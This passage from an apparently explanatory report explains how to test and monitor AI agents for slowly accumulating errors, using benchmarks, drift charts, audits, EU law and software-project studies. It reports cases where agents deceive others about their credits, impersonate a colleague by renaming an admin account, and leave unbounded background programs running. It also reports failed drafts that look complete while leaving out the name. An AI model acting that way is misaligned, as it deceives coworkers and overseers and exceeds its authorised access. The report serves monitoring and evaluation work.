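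Zhu and colleagues tested ten memory systems with several models, and none was best on all four measures. These four systems all used the model GPT-6 Luna:

| Memory system | Facts gone by session 50 | Drop in accuracy on facts still stored | Changed facts answered with a wrong version | Extra facts lost after a change of model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search over the raw conversations | 0% | 37 points | 54% | 0% |
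| MemoryOS | 0% | 22 points | 85% | 0% |
| Notebook that the model edits | 9% | 3 points | 6% | 18% |
| Summary of all but the latest session | 97% | 17 points | 4% | −1% |

The systems that kept everything often retrieved the wrong item. The summary followed changes well but lost almost every fact the user mentioned only once. It scored well in the last column, where the older GPT-4o mini took over the memory at session 30, partly because it had few facts left to lose. When GPT-6 Luna instead took over a notebook from GPT-4o mini, the notebook kept more facts than it would have without the change. A company should therefore repeat its memory tests after every change of model, even if the new model is better overall.

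The 200-session experiments also tested whether a model could count how many times a fact had changed. With the whole history in view, GPT-6 Luna was right 92 per cent of the time when there had been six versions, but only 6 per cent when there had been thirty. An auditor who wants to know how often the office agent has changed Harding's record should count the changes in a log rather than ask the agent.

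### Finding the faulty part

The same wrong answer can have different causes, and AgingBench locates them by replacing parts of the memory with perfect versions. The tester asks each question under three conditions:

1. The agent uses its own memory as usual.
2. Perfect retrieval: the program hands the agent the relevant items from the agent's own notes.
3. Perfect storage and retrieval: the program hands it the relevant passages from the original conversations.

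In both substitutions, the agent also receives the competing items, so it still has to choose between them. If it answers 60 per cent of questions correctly under the first condition, 75 per cent under the second and 95 per cent under the third (illustrative figures), then retrieval accounts for 15 percentage points of the loss and storage for 20. The agent gets the remaining 5 per cent of questions wrong even with the evidence in front of it. Zhu and colleagues treat such a result only as a guide to which part needs repair, because the parts can affect each other.

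In one case, seven systems had to identify the bank that a user's budgeting app connects to. Six gave the same wrong answer, a bank linked to another person's app. Perfect retrieval corrected three of them. It did not help the other three, which had either never stored the right connection in a usable form or lost it. Those three answered correctly only when given the original conversation.

### When a memory fault harms someone else

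If the office agent forgets Harding's payment term and asks a colleague, the colleague loses a minute answering. The fault becomes a side effect if the agent instead posts an invoice with the wrong due date.

Zhu and colleagues tested part of this path by turning questions into tasks. Instead of asking who the user's current nutritionist was, they asked the agent to draft an email to that person. Accuracy fell across the tested systems. Most of the failed drafts looked complete but left out the name, contained a placeholder or used somebody else's name, and only a minority of the wrong replies asked the user for help. Testing with direct questions would therefore overestimate how well the agent does tasks. But nobody received the drafts, and the conversations were synthetic, so the benchmark measures errors that could lead to harm rather than the harm itself.

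A tester can add the missing step by letting the agent send the email or post the invoice in a simulated office, then checking the outgoing messages and the ledger. Suppose, for illustration, that the office agent uses an outdated fact in 2 per cent of tasks, asks about it in a quarter of those cases, and colleagues catch half of the remaining errors in time. Then 0.75 per cent of tasks, or about 1,370 a year, would leave an error in somebody's records. A memory score alone would measure only the first of these three rates.

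### Fifteen days in a simulated town

Some slow effects may arise only when several agents share an environment. In *Emergence World*, Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026) ran five simulated towns of ten agents each for 15 days. The agents could talk, trade credits, vote on rules, steal, hit each other and set fire to buildings, and they died if they ran out of energy. All the towns had the same rules, roles and starting resources, and only the models differed. Four towns each used a different model, and the fifth mixed all four.

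All ten agents survived in both the Claude Sonnet 4.6 town and the Gemini 3 Flash town. The Claude town recorded no crimes, but crimes in the Gemini town rose almost steadily to the end. Every agent in the Grok 4.1 Fast town died within four days. The GPT-5-mini agents committed few crimes but never voted, and they all died too. Three agents survived in the mixed town.

Akkil and colleagues ran each configuration "several times", without giving the number, and report figures for only one representative run of each. They say the numbers varied between runs but the general pattern held. This is reasonable evidence that the choice of model can determine how such a town develops. It isn't enough to rank the models or estimate how often a town collapses, and the researchers say they make no statistical claims about rankings. Even if all ten agents had died in each of three runs, the true chance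 of collapse could be as low as 37 per cent.

Ten agents in one town are also not ten independent tests, because they react to each other. In the mixed town, two Gemini agents committed 216 of the 237 recorded crimes, so the total might have been about half as large if either had behaved differently. Grok agents broke the rules in 4.6 per cent of their actions in their own town and in 0.4 per cent in the mixed one. The researchers attribute the difference to the calmer agents around them, which may be right, but the 0.4 per cent figure comes from three agents in one reported run.

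The study is more useful as a lesson in measurement. The town without crimes had the most confirmed deception, with 18 cases of agents telling others they were out of credits when the ledger showed otherwise. A language model searched every town's logs for possible lies, and the researchers checked its flags against the ledger and other records. They confirmed 12 of the 28 flags in the mixed town, rejected 7 and could not check 9. Some of the rejected flags concerned agents who had truthfully reported a theft or a fire. An office that uses a language model to search its logs for harm should check the flags against its records in the same way.

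### Processes and files that pile up unnoticed

In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues describe a two-week test in February 2026 in which twenty researchers tried to break a group of agents. Each agent ran around the clock on its own virtual machine, with email, a chat service and permission to run any command. In several of the failures, agents started things and did not stop them.

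One researcher asked an agent called Ash to keep a timestamp in a file and watch whether the file went out of date. Ash started two background programs, one to update the file and one to monitor it, and reported that the setup was complete. Neither program had a stopping condition. When the researcher asked what would happen with ten such files, Ash correctly said that they would waste resources and that the programs would be hard to shut down later. It left the two programs running and offered to build a larger version.

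In another test, a researcher told two agents to answer each other's messages. They did so for about an hour before ending the exchange themselves, and one also set up a job to check for new messages indefinitely. Ordinary instructions caused similar trouble. An agent told to check its email and reply where appropriate kept answering messages it had already answered, because nobody had told it when to stop.

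Storage grew in the same way. A researcher who didn't own the agents asked two of them to remember every conversation, and each created a file that grew with every exchange. She then sent more than ten emails with attachments of about 10 megabytes. After the tenth, the email server stopped working, and the agent had not warned its owner about the growing load. The attachments came to only about 100 megabytes, while each agent had 20 gigabytes of storage, so the server probably didn't stop for lack of disk space, and a tester who watched only the disk would have missed the problem.

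The researchers were looking for failures, and they ignored the software's advice not to let strangers talk to an agent. Their cases show that such failures can happen but not how often. In at least one false alarm, an owner shut down an agent to end what looked like an endless loop, but a person had been prompting the agents every few messages.

For the office agent, a tester can list the running programs, scheduled jobs, storage use and outgoing messages after every block of tasks. If, for illustration, one task in 1,000 left a program running for good, about 180 such programs would be running after a year. A test of 300 tasks would probably show none, and a test that resets the machine after each task would never show more than one at a time.

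### Length, order, repetition and uncertainty

A test sequence has to be long enough for failures to appear. Zhu and colleagues followed one fact, a user's favourite cosmetics brand, through two memory systems. Both still held it at session 20. Just after session 24, GPT-4o mini cut its notebook from 91 notes to five in a single update, and none of the five mentioned the brand. The other system, a summary written by GPT-6 Luna, lost the brand between sessions 30 and 35, when the text exceeded its word limit and the program cut off the end. In *World-Model Collapse as a Phase Transition*, Song and Cai (2026) found similarly abrupt failures in a simpler setting, where one more step could turn steady success into failure. Stronger models reached this point later but still failed suddenly. Good results over 40 tasks are therefore weak evidence about results over 400, and 40 tasks is less than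 a tenth of the office agent's daily work.

A tester can save time by starting close to a known limit. For the shared drive that the agent's temporary files would fill in 300 days, the tester can leave only five days' worth of free space at the start. The tester can also save the complete state after a long sequence and run several continuations from it. Froger and colleagues do this in training, running eight continuations from the same saved session. But all eight start with the same earlier mistakes, so a tester should not count them as eight separate histories.

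The order of the tasks can matter too, because an early mistake has more time to spread. Froger and colleagues could not test this because they used one fixed order per sequence. A tester can divide the tasks into three blocks and run them in the orders ABC, BCA and CAB, so that each block runs once in each position. But some tasks can't be reordered. Of the 160 phone tasks that involved carrying out actions, only 95 fitted into sequences in which no task made a later one impossible.

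Repeating one sequence of tasks shows how much the agent varies on the same work, but a tester also needs different sequences to see how the agent would do with other work or another company's files. Tasks within a sequence are not independent, since one bad script can cause thirty failures, so the tester should calculate the uncertainty from whole sequences.

Froger and colleagues use the cluster bootstrap. A program draws sequences at random from the results, with replacement, until it has as many as the original test had, then calculates the average difference between the two conditions. It repeats both steps many times and reports the range that contains the middle 95 per cent of the averages.

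An illustrative test of the office agent shows how much the choice matters. The tester runs eight sequences of 100 requests. In the fresh condition, the agent makes 2 errors per sequence. Without resets, it makes 0, 1, 2, 0, 21, 1, 2 and 1 extra errors, an average of 3.5. If the tester treats all the errors as independent, the 95 per cent interval for that average runs from about 1.6 to 5.4, and persistence seems clearly harmful. An ordinary interval based on the eight sequences runs from about −2.4 to 9.4, so the test has not settled whether persistence is harmful.

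The wide interval comes from one sequence with 21 extra errors, and the tester should find out what happened there before running more. If one sequence in eight really goes that badly, a test of eight sequences has a 34 per cent chance of missing the problem. With 24, the chance falls to about 4 per cent.

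## Detecting slow drift in a live deployment

Even a test of 24 sequences of 100 requests covers less than five days of the office agent's work. After deployment the work changes, colleagues edit the same records, and the company may replace the underlying model. The company therefore has to keep measuring while the agent runs and detect changes too small to stand out on any single day.

### What to record from the first day

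Monitoring uses the same change log and dated copies of the data as the baseline, but the company has to keep making new copies, for example every night. The log and the copies can be checked against each other. If the list gained 12 entries since yesterday and the log accounts for only 11, some person or program is making changes that the log doesn't record.

Each logged change needs a label that identifies its author, and an account name isn't enough. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. The agent, logged into the office chat as an administrator, renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else, and spent the remaining 81 turns waiting for a reply. Anyone who later sorted the chat by display name would credit the agent's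 messages to Turner. The agent should have its own account with an identifier it can't change, and each label should include the task number and the version of the model and its instructions.

A label should also make it possible to trace a change to the information behind it. Ding and colleagues recommend keeping the source and time of everything an agent stores, and linking each outside commitment to the stored item that authorised it. If a wrong due date came from an old note about the supplier Harding, an auditor can use the link to find every other invoice that relied on the same note. In the 435 works they reviewed, researchers paid more attention to storing and retrieving information than to governing or repairing it.

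*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes difficulties that practitioners raised at three workshops. One difficulty was that logs are scattered across many systems. If the ledger and the contact list keep separate logs, the company should at least make both use the same clock and task numbers. Another difficulty was privacy, since detailed logs contain personal data. Qi and colleagues suggest removing unneeded personal details and storing logs in a form that reveals tampering.

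### Checking the same work twice

Some damage is invisible at first. An invoice with a 60-day payment term looks normal until the supplier complains that they expected the money after 30 days. An auditor can allow for this by checking a random sample of 20 of the day's 500 tasks the next day and again 60 days later.

Suppose that 1 per cent of tasks leave a lasting error, that the first check finds 40 per cent of these errors, and that the second brings the total to 90 per cent. (All figures for the office agent in this section are illustrative.) Over 100 days, the 2,000 sampled tasks would contain about 20 errors. The first check would find 8 and the second another 10. A company that relied on the first check alone would put the error rate at 0.4 per cent. With both results, it can multiply recent first-check counts by 18/8, or 2.25, to estimate early how many errors the two checks will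 find in total. If that ratio changes, the first check has become better or worse at finding errors.

The second auditor should not see the first result. They should use the stored snapshots because later edits may have overwritten the evidence. Selection has to be random because volunteers are a biased sample. A participant in the NIST workshops warned that automatic surveys tend to get answers only from unhappy people.

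Auditors can check risky tasks more often if they correct for the uneven sampling when estimating the overall error rate. Suppose 50 of the 500 daily tasks are ambiguous, and each day the auditor checks 16 of those and 4 of the 450 routine ones. After 30 days, the auditor has found 24 errors in 480 ambiguous tasks (5 per cent) and 1 in 120 routine tasks (0.8 per cent). The raw error rate is 25 in 600, or 4.2 per cent. Weighting each group's rate by its share of all tasks gives an estimated overall rate of 1.25 per cent.

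### Why a daily alarm misses a small shift

The agent, the sales staff and the import program together add 11 stray contacts a day on average. Suppose this number varies from day to day with a standard deviation (σ) of 3. A standard control chart gives an alarm when a reading is more than 3σ from the average, here above 20 or below 2. If the readings are normally distributed and nothing has really changed, the chart gives a false alarm about once in 370 readings.

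Now suppose the agent gets slightly worse, and the average rises by half a standard deviation, to 12.5 a day. The chance that any one day crosses a limit is only 0.64 per cent, so the alarm takes 155 days on average. By then the list has about 230 extra strays. The chart is slow because it tests each day's count separately instead of combining the evidence from all the days that were slightly too high.

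### Adding up the excess

The statistician E. S. Page published a remedy in 1954, the cumulative sum chart. It keeps a running total of how far the readings exceed the average, after subtracting a small allowance:

*Sᵢ* = max(0, *Sᵢ*₋₁ + *yᵢ* − *k*)

Here *yᵢ* is the reading's distance from the normal average, measured in standard deviations, and *k* is the allowance. The sum starts at 0, can't fall below 0, and triggers an alarm when it exceeds the decision limit *h*. Without the allowance, ordinary variation would eventually carry the sum past any limit. Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*, gives the best allowance as half the shift to be detected, so *k* is 0.25 for a shift of half a standard deviation. A decision limit of 8.01 then gives about one false alarm in 370 readings, the same rate as the three-sigma chart.

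In stray contacts, the allowance is 0.75 and the decision limit is about 24. Each day the company adds the number of new strays and subtracts 11.75:

| Day | New strays | Calculation | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0 + 10 − 11.75 = −1.75 | 0 |
| 2 | 14 | 0 + 14 − 11.75 | 2.25 |
| 3 | 12 | 2.25 + 12 − 11.75 | 2.5 |
| 4 | 9 | 2.5 + 9 − 11.75 = −0.25 | 0 |
| 5 | 15 | 0 + 15 − 11.75 | 3.25 |
| 6 | 13 | 3.25 + 13 − 11.75 | 4.5 |
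| 7 | 11 | 4.5 + 11 − 11.75 | 3.75 |
| 8 | 16 | 3.75 + 16 − 11.75 | 8 |

No day comes near the three-sigma limit of 20, but the sum is already a third of the way to 24. If the average stays at 12.5, the sum tends to grow by 0.75 a day. A second sum tracks readings that are too low in the same way. A fall in strays may mean that the agent has improved or that the counting has broken.

Siegmund's approximation gives the average number of readings before an alarm on one side:

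average ≈ (*e*^(−2Δ*b*) + 2Δ*b* − 1) / (2Δ²)

In this formula, Δ is the shift minus *k*, and *b* is *h* + 1.166. For a shift of 0.5, Δ is 0.25 and *b* is 9.18, which gives about 29 readings. With no shift, Δ is −0.25 and the formula gives about 740 readings for each side, or about one false alarm every 370 readings for both sides together.

The table compares this chart with the three-sigma chart and with a common default setting, using figures from *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* and JMP's *Using ARL (Average Run Length) to determine the performance* for the first two charts and Siegmund's approximation for the last:

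| Lasting shift | Three-sigma chart | Cumulative sum, *k* = 0.5, *h* = 5 | Cumulative sum, *k* = 0.25, *h* = 8.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (false alarm) | 370 | 465 | 370 |
| 0.25σ | 281 | 139 | 84 |
| 0.5σ | 155 | 38 | 29 |
| 1σ | 44 | 10 | 11 |
| 3σ | 2.0 | 2.6 | 3.3 |

The three-sigma chart is still faster for large shifts, so many users run both, at the price of more false alarms.

After an alarm, an auditor still has to estimate when the change happened. The last day the sum was zero is a reasonable first estimate, but it can be far off. In a worked example in *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, the average rises at reading 8 and the alarm comes at reading 12, but the sum was last zero at reading 1. The auditor should therefore search the logs both before and after the estimated date.

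Neither kind of chart flags a steady rate, but the current 11 strays a day will eventually take the contact list past its 15 per cent limit. The company must therefore also compare each snapshot with the limit.

### What the figures assume

The run lengths assume independent, normally distributed readings, a known average and standard deviation, and a sudden, lasting shift that begins when the sum is at zero. Real data will break some of these assumptions. The software company SigmaXL simulated strongly skewed readings on a cumulative sum chart designed to give one false alarm per 370 readings, and got one per 161 or so. Counts of rare errors are often skewed in this way, so the company running the agent should test its decision limit on its own past data.

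The average also has to be estimated. With 30 days of data, its standard error is 0.18σ, which is most of the 0.25σ allowance. If the estimate is too low by that amount, false alarms occur about every 130 readings instead of every 370. A hundred clean days would cut the standard error to 0.1σ.

Maghsoodloo (2013), in *Cumulative Sum (CUSUM) Control Charts*, describes the chart as mainly a tool for gradual shifts or trends, but its advantage over a three-sigma chart is smaller when the rise is gradual. Suppose the number of new strays rises by 0.01σ, or 0.03 strays, a day. The rise doesn't exceed the allowance until day 25. By an approximate calculation, the cumulative sum raises an alarm at about day 50 on average and the three-sigma chart at about day 90, so the three-sigma chart takes less than twice as long instead of five times as long. A rise ten times slower would take 250 days to exceed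 the allowance, and for most of a year a real alarm would be hard to tell from a false one. The company is more likely to find drift that slow by comparing today's rate with the rate in the first month.

### How a chart goes wrong, and what to do

The most damaging mistake is to re-estimate the normal average from recent data. Suppose the company recalculates it every month from the previous 30 days and restarts the sum at zero. If the daily number of new strays rises by 0.03 each day, as before, the drift adds only about 6 to the sum before the next restart, against a limit of 24. Over a year, new strays would double from 11 to 22 a day, probably without the drift triggering an alarm. A sign of this problem is a "normal" average that moves in the same direction at every revision. The company can prevent it by calculating the average from an early period that auditors have checked, and requiring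 a new audit before anyone changes it.

Correlated readings cause the opposite problem, too many alarms. If one faulty script produces strays for several days, those days are not separate pieces of evidence. A correlation of 0.3 between consecutive days would raise the false alarm rate from one in 370 readings to one in 70, by a rough calculation. A company can detect the correlation by plotting each day's reading against the previous day's. It can then switch to weekly totals, or simulate data with the same correlation and raise the decision limit until false alarms are rare enough.

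A model update often appears as a jump on the release date. Participants in the NIST workshops complained of having to keep up with vendors' rapid releases. Before switching, the company should run the old and new versions on the same tasks in a copy of its data, so that it knows how much of a later jump comes from the model. It can restart one chart for the new version, but should keep another that still uses the original average, because otherwise each in a series of slightly worse versions will look normal. After a restart or repair, the company can begin the sum at half the decision limit. For the default chart in the table, *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* reports that this cuts the average delay in detecting a half-sigma shift from 38 readings to 29, while false alarms rise only slightly, from one in 465 readings to one in 430.

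Charting too many indicators produces frequent false alarms. Twenty independent charts, each with one false alarm in 370 days, would together give one about every 18 days. Staff who investigate several and find nothing may start ignoring the alarms. To get back to one false alarm a year across all twenty charts, the company would have to raise *h* from 8.01 to about 13.9, and a half-sigma shift would then take 52 readings to detect instead of 29. It is usually better to chart a few indicators for the most important components and review the rest by hand every quarter.

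Seasonal changes set off alarms at the same time each month or year, for example when the accounts team closes the books. Counting errors per 100 tasks instead of per day removes the effect of a heavier workload. If the work also becomes harder, the company can compare each December with earlier Decembers, preferably from before the agent was deployed. A seasonal correction based only on the agent's first year would treat any drift in that year as seasonal.

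A language model that judges the agent's work can drift too. Suppose the judge catches 80 per cent of faulty tasks and wrongly flags 2 per cent of good ones. If 2 per cent of tasks are faulty, it flags about 3.6 per cent of all tasks. Then its provider updates it, and it catches only 60 per cent of faulty tasks. If the true fault rate meanwhile rises to 2.7 per cent, the judge still flags about 3.6 per cent of all tasks, so a chart of the flag rate doesn't show that faults have increased by about a third.

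The company can detect this by having the judge re-mark the same few hundred tasks every week and comparing its verdicts with those of people. It should also keep the judge's version fixed for as long as possible. The fixed set will gradually stop resembling current work, so the random human audit still has to continue. With its results, the company can correct the judge's figure:

true rate = (share flagged − false-flag rate) / (catch rate − false-flag rate)

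Before the update this gives (3.56 − 2) / (80 − 2), or 2 per cent.

### Judging single steps or whole histories

A chart can show that strays are increasing, but to find out which of the agent's decisions cause them, the company needs a person or program to read the agent's work. A monitor that scores each step can block a bad action before it happens, but it may lack the context to recognise one. Monitoring the whole history provides that context but usually finds the damage afterwards.

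Wang and colleagues used Claude to annotate the full records of 95 failed runs by teams of language-model agents. The original mistake typically came 18 per cent of the way through a run, and the visible failure followed after a median gap of another 67 per cent of the run. In 72 per cent of the runs, the record contained evidence against the mistake before the failure, but in 88 per cent of those cases no agent acted on it. A monitor that compared each new observation with earlier decisions could have found this evidence in most runs.

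Those results show what evidence was available, but they don't measure how well a monitor would use it. Every run in the sample had failed, so the results can't show how often a monitor would raise false alarms on good runs. The annotations may also be wrong, although the researchers compared them with human labels where they could. In 37 of 88 runs, Claude placed the first mistake earlier than the step that people had marked as decisive. Claude and the human labelers were answering slightly different questions, but an auditor who starts from the obvious error should still check earlier steps.

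Long records are hard to monitor in full. Wang and colleagues excluded records of more than 200,000 characters because no person or model reads those in one pass. If the office agent logs 2,000 characters per task, it produces a million characters a day. A monitor meant to cover the agent's whole history will therefore receive only a selection or a summary, and a summary can omit important details.

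Reviewers may do better to read the history of one record. For the supplier Harding, a program could collect six months of changes to the contact, invoices and shared folders, across all tasks. A reader would then see on one page that the folder was opened to suppliers in March and that the payroll file was moved there in May. A sensible arrangement is to check payments and other irreversible actions one at a time, read a random sample of record histories each month, and read more of them after an alarm.

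### What official guidance and law require

The NIST report draws on the workshops and 87 papers to list unsolved problems in monitoring, including how to detect drift, set a baseline and track performance over a long period. It comes closest to addressing accumulating side effects when Rao and colleagues cite a question about how incident reports can capture harm that is spread over thousands of people and "potentially unobservable at the individual level". The report sets no requirements, offers no method for adding up such harm, and leaves open how often to monitor.

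The European Union's AI Act imposes duties mainly for systems it classes as high-risk, such as some used in hiring or lending. An ordinary bookkeeping agent probably wouldn't be in that class. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 72* requires the provider of a high-risk system to collect and analyse data on its performance throughout its lifetime, including its interaction with other AI systems where relevant. This could include tracking slow harm, but the article doesn't require a baseline, a running total or a limit. The European Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance and a template for the monitoring plan, which could add them.

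High-risk systems must also record events automatically. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12* gives the starting date as 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 26*, as it stood in May 2026, requires the organisation using the system to monitor it and to keep the logs it controls for a period suited to the system's purpose, and for at least six months. That minimum can be too short to trace slow damage. If a wrong payment term first causes a dispute eight months after it was entered, a company that kept logs for only six months would have no record of who entered it.

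The Act's rules on incidents fit gradual harm less well. The definition of a serious incident, quoted by the law firm DLA Piper (2025), covers death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of fundamental-rights law. A slow financial loss might eventually count as serious harm to property, but the definition has no rule for adding up small losses. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) says that reports should help authorities spot "potentially harmful patterns" early, but providers only have to report serious incidents, so authorities may never learn of a pattern made up of minor ones. Tech Policy Press' *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multiagent AI Incidents* criticises the draft for focusing on single failures by single agents and missing cumulative effects.

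*AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) concludes that a high-risk agent whose behaviour drifts untraceably can't currently meet existing EU requirements. It also says that expected adaptation is hard to distinguish from a "substantial modification", which is an unplanned change that affects whether the system complies or alters its intended purpose. An agent that drifts slowly may never undergo a single change large enough to qualify.

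## Comparing places with and without agents

Suppose the chart of stray contacts raises an alarm in April. The agent may have got worse, but the company may also have hired new sales staff or changed the import program that month. The chart can't separate these causes, because it compares the office only with its own past. Similar places that had no agent in April provide the best evidence of what the office's April would have looked like without one.

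The places being compared can be branches, teams, supplier accounts or even single tasks. How far the company can trust the comparison depends mainly on why some got the agent and others didn't.

### Random assignment

Managers who choose freely might give the agent to their most enthusiastic team or to the one with the worst backlog, and either choice would distort the comparison. If the company assigns the agent at random, such differences balance out on average, including those nobody thought to measure.

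*Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (2026) describes an experiment at Alibaba in August 2024 that covered 647 customer service workers and 680,676 chats. Alibaba randomly assigned some workers to supervise an AI agent on the chats it could handle, while the others handled every chat themselves. The sample was large enough to reveal small effects that appear within two weeks. But Alibaba gave the agent to everyone after 17 days, which left no control group for measuring effects that take months, such as workers losing their skills.

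A randomised trial can also test what happens when other people take over the work. In *Echoes of AI* (2025), a trial with 151 participants, developers first added a feature to a web application, some with an AI assistant and some without. Other developers then received these programs at random and extended them without AI. The researchers found no systematic difference in how easy the programs were to extend. This result is reassuring for one handover of one feature, but the trial didn't test code that an agent has worked on for months.

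Staff can undermine random assignment after the teams are assigned. Those in the group without the agent may borrow it, or hold back jobs they would hate to do by hand. The company should set the list of tasks before assigning teams at random. It should also analyze every team in its original group, even if the team stops using the agent, because the teams that stop may be the ones with the most trouble.

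### Staggered introduction

A company that wants every team to have the agent can still randomize the order in which teams get it. If six teams start one month apart, the teams still waiting show what happens without the agent. Athey and Imbens (2018) prove in *Design-based Analysis in Difference-In-Differences Settings with Staggered Adoption* that when the starting dates are random, a standard difference-in-differences comparison gives an unbiased estimate of a weighted average of the effects. The company can also stop the rollout if the first teams run into trouble.

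However, the comparison group shrinks. By the fifth month only one team is still waiting for the agent, and from the sixth there are none, so the first team's errors after a year can't be compared with those of a team without the agent. Leaving one or two teams without it for the whole year would help.

Analysts looking for slow harm should compare teams that have the agent only with teams that don't have it yet. *A Generalized Difference-in-Differences Estimator for Randomized Stepped-Wedge and Observational Staggered Adoption Settings* (2024) breaks a staggered rollout down into comparisons of two units in two periods. Six teams over six months give 225 of these, and some pair a team that has just started with one that started long ago. Suppose that in one month the agent's accumulated damage raises the older team's error rate by 2 per 1,000 entries, while the new team's rate rises by 1.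 Subtracting the older team's increase from the new team's gives −1, as if the agent prevented errors.

### Difference-in-differences

Often the agent is already in place and nobody drew lots. The company can then compare how much things changed in offices with and without the agent, a method called difference-in-differences. The table shows wrong ledger entries per 1,000. (All figures for the company's offices in this section are illustrative.)

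| Offices | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the agent | 4.0 | 7.0 | +3.0 |
| Without the agent | 5.0 | 6.5 | +1.5 |
| Difference | −1.0 | +0.5 | **+1.5** |

The difference-in-differences estimate is that the agent added (7.0 − 4.0) − (6.5 − 5.0) = 1.5 errors per 1,000. This estimate removes the lasting difference between the two groups of offices and the effect of anything that changed both groups equally, such as a change in tax rules. Comparing before and after only in the offices with the agent would give 3, and comparing the two groups only in the "after" column would give 0.5.

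The estimate is correct only if both groups would have changed by the same amount without the agent, which is called the parallel trends assumption. Nobody can observe this directly, and "the same amount" can mean the same number of errors or the same percentage. Errors in the offices without the agent rose by 1.5, or 30 per cent. If errors in the other offices would also have risen by 30 per cent without the agent, they would have reached 5.2, and the agent's effect would be 1.8 instead of 1.5.

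Data from before adoption can show whether the assumption is plausible. Egami and Yamauchi (2021), in *Using Multiple Pre-treatment Periods to Improve Difference-in-Differences and Staggered Adoption Designs*, explain that with data from several periods before adoption, analysts can check the trends, estimate the effect more precisely and rely on a weaker assumption. For example, suppose that over an equally long earlier period, errors per 1,000 rose by 1.5 in the offices that later got the agent and by 0.5 in the others. Errors in the first group were already rising faster, by 1 per 1,000. If that difference would have continued without the agent, only 0.5 of the estimated effect of 1.5 is due to the agent.

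Analysts can make parallel trends more likely by matching, which means choosing comparison offices that were similar to the adopting offices in size, workload and recent growth before adoption. Matching can only account for characteristics that were recorded, so if the adopting offices also had more ambitious managers, matching on workload won't remove that difference.

### Software projects that adopted coding agents

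Open-source software suits this method because each project's history is public. *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* (Agarwal, He and Vasilescu, 2026) dated adoption from a project's first pull request by a coding agent. It compared projects month by month with similar ones that had not adopted agents, or had not yet done so. The sample contained 401 projects with no visible earlier AI tools, matched to 606 controls, and 117 that already used code editors with built-in AI, matched to 73 controls.

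| Average change after adoption | New to AI | Earlier AI tools |
|---|---|---|
| Code complexity | +35% | +43% |
| Automatic warnings about the code | +18% | +19% (not significant) |
| Lines of code added per month | +77% | −6% (not significant) |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) per month | +36% | +3% (not significant) |

Complexity here is a score for how hard code is to follow, and the warnings come from a program that scans code for likely faults. In the projects with earlier AI tools, commits rose by 16 to 28 per cent around the time of adoption, then fell below the expected level. Complexity stayed high, so these projects seem to have kept the added complexity after losing the increase in commits.

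The estimates in the second column are much less certain because they come from fewer projects. The published standard errors give a 95 per cent interval of about −5 to +49 per cent for the 19 per cent rise in warnings. The intervals for complexity overlap, at about 20 to 51 per cent in the first group and 14 to 79 per cent in the second, so the results don't show that agents do more damage in projects with earlier AI tools.

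Agarwal and colleagues also caution that some differences in warnings and complexity appeared before adoption. In the projects with earlier AI tools, complexity was already significantly raised two months before the first agent pull request, so either the recorded adoption date is too late or something else was changing these projects. The researchers don't think the early differences amount to a sustained trend, but call them concerning. The increase in complexity is fairly good evidence of harm in the projects without earlier AI tools and weaker evidence in the projects with them.

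An earlier study, *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025), found a similar pattern when it compared 806 projects that adopted the AI code editor Cursor with 1,380 that didn't. Warnings rose by 30 per cent and complexity by 42 per cent, while the gain in speed disappeared after two months. The two studies share researchers, methods and measuring software, so any flaw in the method would affect both.

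Average effects can hide large differences between projects. In *A Few Pages of Markdown*, Denisov-Blanch, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) checked the projects in the agent study for configuration files, such as written coding rules, that tell an AI tool how to work in a project. Among projects new to AI, complexity rose by 53 per cent in those without such files and 27 per cent in those with them, while warnings rose by 24 and 14 per cent respectively.

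The study can't establish that a few pages of rules halve the damage. The researchers looked for the rule files at the end of the period, so some teams may have written them after adopting the agent. Projects with the files were also far more popular, and their teams may review code more carefully or use better models. If the two complexity estimates are treated as independent, the gap between them is only about 1.3 standard errors, so it could also be due to chance. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues present the result as a hypothesis. A company could test it cheaply by giving written rules to a random half of its teams.

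### Evidence that agents' code needs no more maintenance

Kraishan (2026) reached a more favourable conclusion in *Not All Agents Are Equal* after following 26,283 merged pull requests for 90 days each. For every pull request, he counted later commits to the file it had changed most and divided that count by the number of lines in the original change. None of the five agents he studied had a higher maintenance burden per line than human developers.

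He also looked for reverts, in which developers undo a change:

| Author of the change | Reverted within 90 days |
|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex | 6.1% |
| Claude Code | 10.5% |
| Cursor | 11.4% |
| Human developers | 11.5% |
| GitHub Copilot | 12.5% |
| Devin | 14.5% |

Only the figures for Codex and Devin differ significantly from the figure for humans. Developers chose which agent to use for each job, so Codex may have received easier work. The count also relies on the wording of commit messages, so it misses cases where somebody rewrote the code without saying so.

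*How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh, 2026) reports a similar result. It compares 2,275 merged pull requests from agents with 2,275 from people. The agents' pull requests were about as likely to introduce bugs as those from people, or less likely, though most of the differences were not statistically significant.

### How both results can hold

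The favourable and unfavourable studies measured different things:

| | Agarwal and colleagues | Kraishan |
|---|---|---|
| Unit of analysis | A whole project in one month | One merged change |
| Compared with | Similar projects without agents | People's changes in projects that also have agents |
| Outcome | Complexity and warnings | Later commits and reverts |
| Treatment of volume | Measures the whole project, however much it grows | Divides later commits by the size of the change |
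| Follow-up | Six months after adoption, while new changes keep arriving | 90 days after each change |

If an agent increases the volume of work, the error rate can fall while the total number of errors rises. Suppose an accounts team makes 10,000 entries a month with 100 errors. With an agent, it makes 15,000 entries a month with 135 errors. The error rate has fallen from 1.0 to 0.9 per cent, but the auditor has 35 per cent more errors to find.

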